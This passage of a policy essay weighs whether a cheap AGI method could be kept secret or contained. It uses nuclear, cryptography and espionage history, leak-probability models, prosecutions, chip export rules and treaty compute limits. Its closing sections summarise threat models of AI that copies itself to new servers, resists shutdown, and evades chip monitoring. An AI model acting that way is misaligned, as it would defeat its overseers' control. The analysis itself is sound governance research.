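Physicists began to keep atomic research secret before governments made them. In February 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in America, held back a paper, and colleagues did the same. One of the unpublished results showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher quote an official history that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

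This is probably the best example of secrecy working. It depended on a rival that had few scientists and didn't discover its own mistake. People trying to rebuild an AGI method could make a similar mistake, but if experiments were cheap, thousands of people could run them and check one another's results.

Secrecy can also alert outsiders to the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the physicists who used to publish them must be working on a bomb. If several well-known AI researchers stopped publishing in the same month, their colleagues would probably draw a similar conclusion.

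Soviet intelligence had much better information by 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. At the time, American officials were still hiding the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself published a report by the physicist Henry Smyth on how the Manhattan Project had made its uranium and plutonium. General Groves wanted the report to set clear limits on what the project's scientists could discuss. Smyth left out the design of the bomb, including implosion, but the report revealed which ways of making the materials had worked. The Soviet authorities had it translated and printed in large numbers.

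The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. That was four years and six weeks after the first American test. Groves had predicted it could take the Soviets as long as 20 years. Less than two months before the test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. If so, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years finding uranium and building reactors and processing plants, which it would have had to do even with complete American blueprints. A cheap AGI method would not require comparable work, so only secrecy could delay others.

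Secrecy in peacetime also needed the scientists' cooperation. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, suggests that leading academics accepted secrecy more easily because many of them had worked on the wartime project. Most AI researchers have no such experience, and many are used to posting their results online.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because the recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis did not know how to build such a system, but in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, solved the problem within a day of hearing about it. Their colleague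 Malcolm Williamson soon found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, long after academics in the United States had found all three ideas independently.

| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages need no shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
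| A working system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ kept the secret for 27 years, with no known leak to the academics, but it was the only one with the ideas for just two to six of those years. It gained little from that lead because computers were still too slow to make much use of the ideas.

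American officials tried to discourage the academics. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the professional body that published some of their work that it might be breaking export law, but the academics carried on. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, then withdrew the order within months after protests. These officials knew whom to warn, whereas a government guarding a cheap AGI method would often not know who else was close to finding it.

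### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. His purpose was to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come to light. Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that at least one does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the average rate of leaks, so the probability of exposure within *t* years is:

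*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had revealed, assuming that the chance of exposure in each case had reached at least 50 per cent by the time it happened. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden disclosed. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff had known about it for six years. The highest, about 245 in a million, came from misleading forensic work at the FBI, which he assumed 500 people had known about for six years.

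| People who know | Exposed within 5 years, lowest leak rate | Exposed within 5 years, highest leak rate | Time to a 50 per cent chance, lowest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 per cent | 11 per cent | About 1,700 years |
| 1,000 | 2 per cent | 66 per cent | 170 years |
| 30,000 | 44 per cent | 99 per cent | 6 years |

The figure of 1,700 years is a good reason to distrust the lowest rate, which is so low because Grimes counted the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM. He did this deliberately, to favour the conspirators, but for an AGI project it makes secrecy look much too easy. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the rate per person would be 100 times higher, and a group of 100 would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure within five years. Even Grimes's highest rate is about 40 times lower than the 1 per cent a year in the earlier example of a five-person team.

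Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also objects to the choice of cases. Nobody can count the secrets that have never come out, so a sample of exposed ones may make leaks look too common. The three cases also have little in common. In the third, the Tuskegee study, American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated while openly describing the study in medical journals. Hagen adds, following the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who revealed these scandals were not conspirators. These errors bias the estimate in different directions, so nobody can tell the true rate of leaks from three cases.

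Grimes also made a mathematical mistake, which he corrected in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016). The mistake affected groups whose size changes over time, so it doesn't affect the table above, which assumes a constant size. An article in Little Atoms fairly described even the corrected model as a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged in.

For AGI, the model's greatest weakness is that Grimes considered only exposure by people in the group and excluded discovery by outsiders. He also had public scandals in mind, but a spy such as Fuchs can give a secret to one government without the public learning of it.

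Independent rediscovery would matter even more. If outsiders find a method like this at random, on average once every three years (within the range of the GCHQ cases), the chance that somebody finds it within two years is 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49 per cent. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance that one of 100 insiders leaks it in the same period is under 0.1 per cent. With those numbers, halving the staff and monitoring the rest constantly would make almost no difference to how long the method stayed exclusive.

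### Whether AGI work should be secret

The main argument for secrecy is that it would delay others. Outsiders would have to work out the method themselves, as the Nth Country physicists did when they designed a bomb, and some who could have followed written instructions would fail. Secrecy would therefore hold back careless imitators the most, though a group capable of rebuilding AGI could still be careless.

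Secrecy might also make the first developers more careful. Nick Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing code and scientific results could leave competing projects so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on testing and still be first, but not if its rivals are only a month behind.

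Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods and about a project's goals is probably good, and that openness in general may make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Like Bergal, he notes that secrecy can make it harder to recruit good researchers.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secret projects in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months, leaving perhaps a few dozen people to judge whether the system is safe. They would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe what suited them, and nobody outside would know enough to object if they were wrong. Even if the system were safe, they would control it and could use it to help them take over the government.

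Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals were already moving about as fast as they could, and that China would learn of a secret American project anyway. He now wants companies to publish what their best systems can do and their evidence that those systems are safe. He would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the systems under close monitoring, while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

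His argument about rivals fits large companies that already know they are in a race. It applies less well to a cheap, unexpected discovery, because openness would show any rivals who still assumed that AGI needed a huge data centre that it doesn't. His worry about too few people checking the system, though, is even more serious when the whole project is five friends.

A government could try to meet both concerns by letting outsiders test the system without telling them how it was made or how little hardware it used. If it brought in 100 specialists for two years, the chance of a leak from them would be between 0.1 and 5 per cent at Grimes's rates. That risk seems reasonable to accept in return for having competent people look for faults. The actual risk could be higher, since the specialists could ask the AGI how to build another.

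### How much delay would be worth having

The value of a delay depends on what people can finish before it ends. Two weeks would hardly matter, since Byrnes expects one training run to take about that long. A few months would let software companies fix many of the flaws that an AGI could exploit, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos. Eight months would cover the ordinary American rule-making process, if Congress had already passed the law. The strictest security in RAND's scheme can take years to set up.

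How much a little more time helps therefore depends on whether it is enough to finish new defences. If they take a year to build, keeping the method secret for eight months instead of two achieves little, but keeping it secret for fourteen months instead of eight allows them to be finished.

Ordinary progress limits how long secrecy can preserve an advantage. If the discovery cut the compute needed for training 1,000-fold, everyone else could match that reduction without learning the secret. At the rates of improvement given earlier, this would take between 20 months and a little over six years. This assumes that the known methods can produce AGI at all. If they cannot, the secret could be worth keeping for longer, provided nobody else found it.

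Officials would also have to give up some secrecy to use the time it gave them. Software companies cannot prepare for attacks nobody has warned them about, and legislators will not pay for defences against a system they have never heard of. A warning could describe what the system can do and leave out the method and its cost, but many recipients would guess that somebody had built AGI, and some would start looking for a way to do the same.

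## What arresting or restricting the researchers would achieve

A government that could not legally forbid publication might try to detain the discoverers instead. Police could separate the team, stop their work and cut off most of their contact with outsiders. They could seize computers and notes, and questioning might reveal who else knew the method. But arrests would not retrieve copies already sent, and the government could not detain anyone in a country that refused to cooperate.

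### What has to go right

Arrests would contain a cheap AGI method only if all of the following were true:

- Officials learned of the discovery early.
- They knew everyone who understood the method or had a copy.
- All of those people were in the country, or in one that would hand them over.
- The police acted before anyone had shared the method more widely.

Officials would see few signs of a small team that paid for its own gaming graphics cards. They would most likely hear of it from someone a team member had told, and by then the secret would have spread beyond the team.

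It is difficult to identify every holder, and missing one is enough for the effort to fail. The table assumes that the police have the same chance of catching each holder in time, independently of the others.

| People with the method | Chance of catching all, at 99 per cent each | Chance of catching all, at 90 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 20 | 82 per cent | 12 per cent |
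| 100 | 37 per cent | 0.003 per cent |

Officials could improve these odds by waiting until they had identified the last few people, but waiting would also give everyone more time to share the method.

Police in a democracy also need evidence of a crime. Criminal laws against stealing a company's method would not apply to researchers who invented the method themselves, and no American law clearly forbids private citizens to publish their own algorithm. Prosecutors could look for some other charge, but a judge would normally review the arrest within about two days and might release the researchers.

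### What an arrest would reveal

People regularly announce that they have built AGI, and hardly anyone takes them seriously. If the police arrested one of them, many more people would take that person's claim seriously. If several supposed AGI methods were already circulating online, the arrest would also show readers which one to try first.

American courts usually make criminal charges public. The indictment of Linwei Ding described seven categories of trade secrets stolen from Google, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An indictment over AGI could leave out every technical detail and still help rivals, who would learn the discoverers' names and could read their earlier papers. If rivals heard that police had arrested five neuroscientists and seized three gaming computers, they would also know which lines of research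 to drop.

Prosecutors can ask a judge to seal the charges, and an authoritarian government can detain people without announcing it. The researchers' families and colleagues would still notice that they were missing. A friend who had a copy of their work and was undecided about what to do with it might publish it in protest, much as newspapers printed the hydrogen bomb material after a court tried to suppress it.

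### Whether the know-how would be lost

The best argument for concentrating on people is that they may know much that isn't in the files. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American weapons designers told them that the work depended on judgement built up over years beside experienced colleagues. Computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, and a good designer knew when not to trust them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, this judgement would die out. Later generations would have to reinvent much of the skill even with the documents, so the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb.

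The Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build a first bomb than Los Alamos had, even though Fuchs had spied for the Soviets and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, so the delays are weaker evidence than they seem that bomb-building knowledge is hard to transfer.

Fogbank, a secret material used in an American warhead, is a better example. The United States stopped making it in 1989 and needed more in the 2000s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process had been kept and that nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was not good enough. They eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had improved the product, and that modern purification removed it. Even the workers of the 1980s could not have explained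 the problem, because they had not known that the impurity mattered.

Software differs from Fogbank because training code contains every instruction the computer follows, including settings that its authors chose by accident and never thought about again. Someone who runs the same code on the same data gets the lucky accidents too. Using a finished model takes even less know-how. Tacit knowledge would therefore protect a five-page description of a method fairly well, the code much less, and the weights hardly at all.

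Running a large training job takes skill that engineers seldom write down, but part of that skill is coping with unreliable hardware. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the job by hand at least 35 times in two months. An amateur training an AGI on a few GPUs would face far fewer failures.

The amateur could also learn by trial and error, whereas American nuclear weapons designers have had no test explosions to learn from since 1992. If each training run took two weeks, 1,000 hobbyists working separately could make 26,000 attempts in a year and share what worked.

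MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore applies to AGI only while the method exists as half-working code and ideas in a few researchers' heads. Removing those researchers then could set the work back by years, but their skill matters much less once somebody has shared working code. Arrests would be most effective before the researchers had anything to show, but officials would have little reason to know about them at that stage.

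### Detained and murdered nuclear scientists

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British government held ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, without charge at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. It hid microphones in the rooms. On 6 August the scientists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe it at first, and that night he guessed that such a bomb would need about a tonne of the right kind of uranium. On 14 August he gave the others a lecture on how the bomb worked, in which he estimated the uranium needed in kilograms and was roughly correct.

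Heisenberg had no laboratory, but he now knew that the bomb worked. Historians still argue about how much he had understood during the war, but detention plainly did not stop him from thinking. It did keep his conclusions inside the house and all ten men away from the Soviet Union.

The Allies had nearly every advantage in detaining the German nuclear scientists held at Farm Hall. They had won the war, occupied much of Germany and sent a special mission to find the scientists. They still could not reach everyone, and other German specialists went to work on the Soviet bomb. The case was also easier because the prisoners had no working design that could already have leaked.

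In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He went home in December 1975 with stolen plans and used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme. Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the authorities had been ready to arrest Khan but that the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could watch him. If so, officials knew about Khan early and could have arrested him, but gave up their best chance to stop him in the hope of learning more.

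Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a bomb design. Pakistan confined Khan to his house in February 2004 and refused to let foreign investigators question him. A court freed him five years later. Swiss investigators meanwhile found plans for a more compact bomb on computers belonging to members of the network. Nobody could be sure who else had the network's sensitive information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned in 2008 that much of it was in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on.

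Breaking up the network still did some good, because its customers needed precision parts as well as drawings, and arrests could cut off the supply of parts. Libya never managed to enrich uranium with what it had bought. Buyers of a cheap AGI method would need no further deliveries, so arresting the seller would achieve less.

Killing researchers is far graver than arresting them, but Iran's experience gives some idea of how much the permanent loss of specialists sets a country back. Attackers murdered four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. The number of centrifuges Iran had installed more than doubled from early 2010 to late 2013. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead in November 2020. Within a week, Iran's parliament voted to enrich uranium to a higher level,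 and this enrichment began in January 2021.

Enrichment is a poor measure of how much these deaths harmed Iran's nuclear programme, because thousands of people can run centrifuges but few can design a warhead. In June 2025 Israel targeted the warhead experts, killing at least 14 scientists and engineers during its air campaign. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said that losing the whole group had set the programme back by years.

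Other assessments that summer did not separate the effect of the scientists' deaths from that of the Israeli and American bombing of nuclear sites. An early report by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the total delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months and said that bombing could not undo its knowledge. It is therefore unknown how much of the delay came from killing scientists. If it was a year or two, that was partly because Iran still had a weapon to build, and a group that already had working AGI would have no equivalent work left to delay.

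### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding's case is the best-documented attempt to use criminal law against someone who took AI secrets, and most of the conditions for a successful prosecution were in place. He lived in the United States, investigators knew his name, and his employer helped them. According to the Department of Justice, he copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was also founding an AI company in China during that period. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

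Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. If one training run took two weeks, someone with a cheap AGI method could have completed more than 40 runs in that time.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage charges, which require proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria saw no sign that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that he had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

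The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal.

A year in prison might deter an engineer with a good salary, but it would be less likely to deter someone who believed publishing AGI would save the world or who expected to become extremely rich from it.

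Google detected the copying, reported it and testified at the trial, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the material is "still gone". The damage was limited because the documents described the chips and software that let Google run thousands of processors as one supercomputer, and using them would have required an enormous data centre. That requirement gave the authorities time they would not have if a stolen method could run on a gaming card.

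They also had trouble reaching the people abroad who might have profited. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. A note by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the beneficiaries of a theft are overseas. It describes a law that lets the government impose sanctions instead. The Trump administration first used that law in February 2026.

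On 19 October the administration used this law against Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the US Treasury's official listing, freezes property that MiraclePlus's funds hold under American jurisdiction and bans almost all transactions with those funds.

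China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply to the US sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Sanctions may make investors more careful about whom they fund. But these sanctions came more than four years after the first files left Google's network, and they cannot take information back from anyone who already has it.

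### Travel limits

Governments can also try to keep researchers at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage over China. The next month *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

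Travel limits make it harder for a foreign company or spy to recruit a researcher in person. They don't stop a researcher from sending a message from home, and a method short enough to memorise would fit in one. They protect tacit knowledge better, because people pass it on mainly by working together.

The United States once tried to hold a scientist until his knowledge went out of date. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 officials accused him of being a communist, detained him for about two weeks and then kept him from leaving the country for five years. He returned to China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme. Some of what he knew about American rockets was out of date by then, but he could still train engineers and organise research.

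The Soviet Union did something similar with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner who had helped develop its uranium centrifuge. It moved him to harmless work for about two years before releasing him in 1956, and it did not let him take any notes with him. Zippe rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. The plans Khan stole were for later centrifuges of the same type.

### Monitoring research before a discovery

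A government could also restrict a whole field before anyone made the discovery. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes that states control hardware, restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and check that other states are doing the same. Barnett suggests that inspectors could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

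This approach avoids the worst problem with arrests, which is that they come after there is something to leak. How well it works depends on how many people must be monitored. Barnett, citing Scher and colleagues, says that relatively few researchers can now make a real difference to the most advanced AI, so a government could not easily recruit the best of them into a secret project unnoticed.

If inspectors interviewed each person for an hour a month, interviewing a thousand researchers would take 12,000 hours a year, or the time of about seven full-time interviewers. If a million people had the skills to make the discovery, it would take about 7,000 interviewers, and most of the interviews would be with people who had no intention of building AGI.

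A list of researchers to arrest or restrict could be short and still miss the people who make a cheap breakthrough. Inspectors would start with the people who build frontier LLMs, because they have the best track record. That list would leave out many of the brain-inspired researchers Byrnes has in mind. Adding them would mean monitoring parts of neuroscience and university computer science, where most projects have nothing to do with AGI.

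Barnett also warns that researchers could move to countries that refused to take part, and that states might not let inspectors see their classified programmes. A large country that stayed out could offer jobs to the researchers whom other countries had told to stop.

### When AI does the research

All these measures depend on the knowledge and skill being in people's heads. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

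Byrnes allows 30 person-years of research for the last stage before superintelligence. Three people would need ten years to do that work on their own, or one year with AI systems that did the work of 27 more researchers. Inspectors who judged people by their published record might never consider the three important enough to interview.

AI would also supply some of the tacit knowledge that makes researchers hard to replace. A beginner whose training run failed could ask a model what had gone wrong instead of finding an experienced colleague. If police arrested the members of a group that already had AGI, any copy outside police control could continue their research and explain the method to whoever was running it.

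Governments, too, could use AI to search research papers for forbidden work. That would make monitoring cheaper but would not help much with unpublished work. For now, the strongest models run mostly in data centres, where their owners can see how people use them, so research done with them still leaves traces. A model that did good research on a home computer would leave far fewer.

### The civil-liberties objection

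Arresting people for what they have discovered would punish them before they had harmed anyone, and perhaps before they had decided what to do with the discovery. The government would have to predict which ideas were dangerous, and most of the people it investigated would be innocent. It could also use this power against its critics or its friends' commercial rivals, since outsiders could not examine secret evidence that a method was dangerous.

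States already restrict people who work with nuclear secrets or dangerous germs, and supporters could cite this as a precedent. But those people mostly accept the rules when they take the job, and they need unusual materials or a special laboratory. Restrictions on cheap AGI would apply to people who had not agreed to any such rules and were using ordinary computers at home.

The burden would probably fall more heavily on researchers with links to China. Judge Chhabria let the espionage charges against Ding go ahead in April 2025, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over their links with China. One of them was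 Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Police arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

Such cases may also drive other researchers abroad. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the United States. Any who left would take their skills with them and be out of reach of American police.

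## Whether use could be stopped after the method is public

Once the method is public, arresting its discoverers achieves little, so a government that wants to stop people from using it has to control computers. Most proposals for restraining advanced AI already concentrate on hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Governments can block chip sales much more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading. They can also measure computing power, and only a few companies perform the key steps in making AI chips.

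These advantages depend on AI needing a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so the controls they have in mind would not cover a gaming computer at home. They also say that better algorithms and hardware could make such controls less effective.

### How a limit on training would work

Barnett describes a plan based on the proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also limit research, and rival states would inspect one another, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted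 intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties.

Under the treaty, states would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. The table compares these limits with GPT-4 and with some estimates for a cheap AGI.

| Training run | Compute | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned |
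| AGI, from 20 years of human learning | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| AGI, at a thousandth of GPT-4's compute | About 10²² FLOP | On the border of monitoring |
| AGI trained for two weeks on one RTX 5090 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Free of any control |

The last two rows use estimates from Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022, and perhaps only one gaming card. The one-card run is about one-eightieth the size of the smallest run the treaty covers.

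States could lower the thresholds, but lower thresholds would cover more ordinary computing. One gaming card would reach a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP in less than two weeks. A student rendering an animated film could use that much, and an official who saw only the electricity bill could not tell whether the card had been rendering a film or running an AGI.

The rest of the plan has the same weakness. Gathering chips into monitored data centres works if the chips left outside are too few or too slow to matter. Tracking new chips works if the ones already sold cannot run the method. Barnett's plan also lets people keep using existing models, because it assumes that nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous one. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, or if somebody could modify it or use it to build a model that could.

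### What chip controls achieve today

Chips are still a constraint on the AI that companies build now. Chinese companies have avoided some American export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips.

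*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also generally requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. It formally removes the export category for model weights, which the government had stopped enforcing in 2025.

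The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. A company just below the limit, running its chips at full speed, would need more than four years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about nine days to perform the 6 × 10²³ FLOP in the estimate based on human learning. The limit would therefore hamper frontier LLMs but is far too high to affect a cheap AGI.

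The rule may already be changing companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said that better American defences against distillation had delayed the model, and that the chip rule could push its release into early 2027 or later. These accounts are forecasts, not measured delays, because they come from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect.

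A shortage of chips also gives companies a reason to find methods that need less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI, which was short of computing power, released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doubts that knowing where the data centres are would help governments much, but he assumes that somebody has already found a much cheaper method. The difficulties of Moonshot and Z.AI are good evidence that today's LLMs need a lot of compute, but not that a different kind of AI would.

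### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could recover from each. The table lists those that matter most for a leaked method.

| What happens | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress lowers the compute that dangerous models need | Almost impossible |
| A new kind of AI needs far less compute, or models become more capable by running for longer | Almost impossible |
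| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Its weights become public | Almost impossible |
| Somebody releases a model that can survive and spread without human help | Almost impossible |
| Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new chip production | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train large models across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Developers find ways to deceive the monitoring of chips | Reversible |

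These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Inspectors can fix a faulty monitoring system, and a determined government can sometimes find missing chips, but it cannot remove an algorithm from public knowledge once it is public.

Governments cannot reverse ordinary algorithmic progress, but they can respond to it by lowering the size above which computing clusters are monitored. This works until the threshold reaches clusters too small and numerous to monitor. A sudden breakthrough could push the required threshold below that point before governments had agreed to lower it at all.

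The losses also cause one another. A cheaper kind of AI makes it easier to train a dangerous model, and once that model exists, somebody can release or steal it. If a cheap AGI leaked, governments could suffer all five almost irreversible losses within months.

If an AGI could act without human help, governments would have to deal with the software as well as its users. Barnett describes models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some of these might spread widely and do little damage. Shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extremely difficult, because taking away its users' computers might not remove the copies it had made elsewhere.

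Governments might also not know when they were about to lose control. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, while it is fairly cheap. They would have paid for some unnecessary record-keeping if the breakthrough never came, but if it came and they had no records, they could not reconstruct the missing years of sales.

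### Deleting the copies

A government could order websites to take down the method and the weights, and order everyone who had downloaded them to delete their copies. This would prevent some use, since many people give up when a file is hard to find. But if 10,000 people had the weights and 99.9 per cent of them obeyed, ten people would still have copies, and any one of them could share the weights again.

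Officials could not even prove that a cooperative company had deleted everything. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A company can show that it has a file by producing it, but it has no comparable way to show that it doesn't. Barnett notes that even with tamper-proof logs of the whole training run, someone might have extracted the weights through physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer owns the machines.

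If the United States trained an AGI, then changed its mind and destroyed every copy, China would still have reason to suspect that one had survived, and might build its own AGI as a precaution. Barnett thinks creating a dangerous model should at least lead to continued surveillance of its developer, but warns that copies might have got out before the surveillance began.

Authorities have a better chance if only a small group has the weights. They might stop the files from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Trying to delete a five-page method would hardly be worthwhile, because people who had read it could write it out again.

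### Monitoring what chips run

If people have a model that governments cannot delete, governments could try to control inference. Barnett describes two ways to do this in a data centre. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models. Both let the owner continue ordinary work, which makes monitoring easier to accept than switching the chips off. States that did not trust the monitoring could still agree to disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check that the chips had no power.

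Use would be hard to stop because a government would have to watch so many places. If a model takes 100,000 GPUs to train but runs on eight, the government has to watch clusters 12,500 times smaller than the one that trained it. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very probably run on a cluster too small for the original plan to cover.

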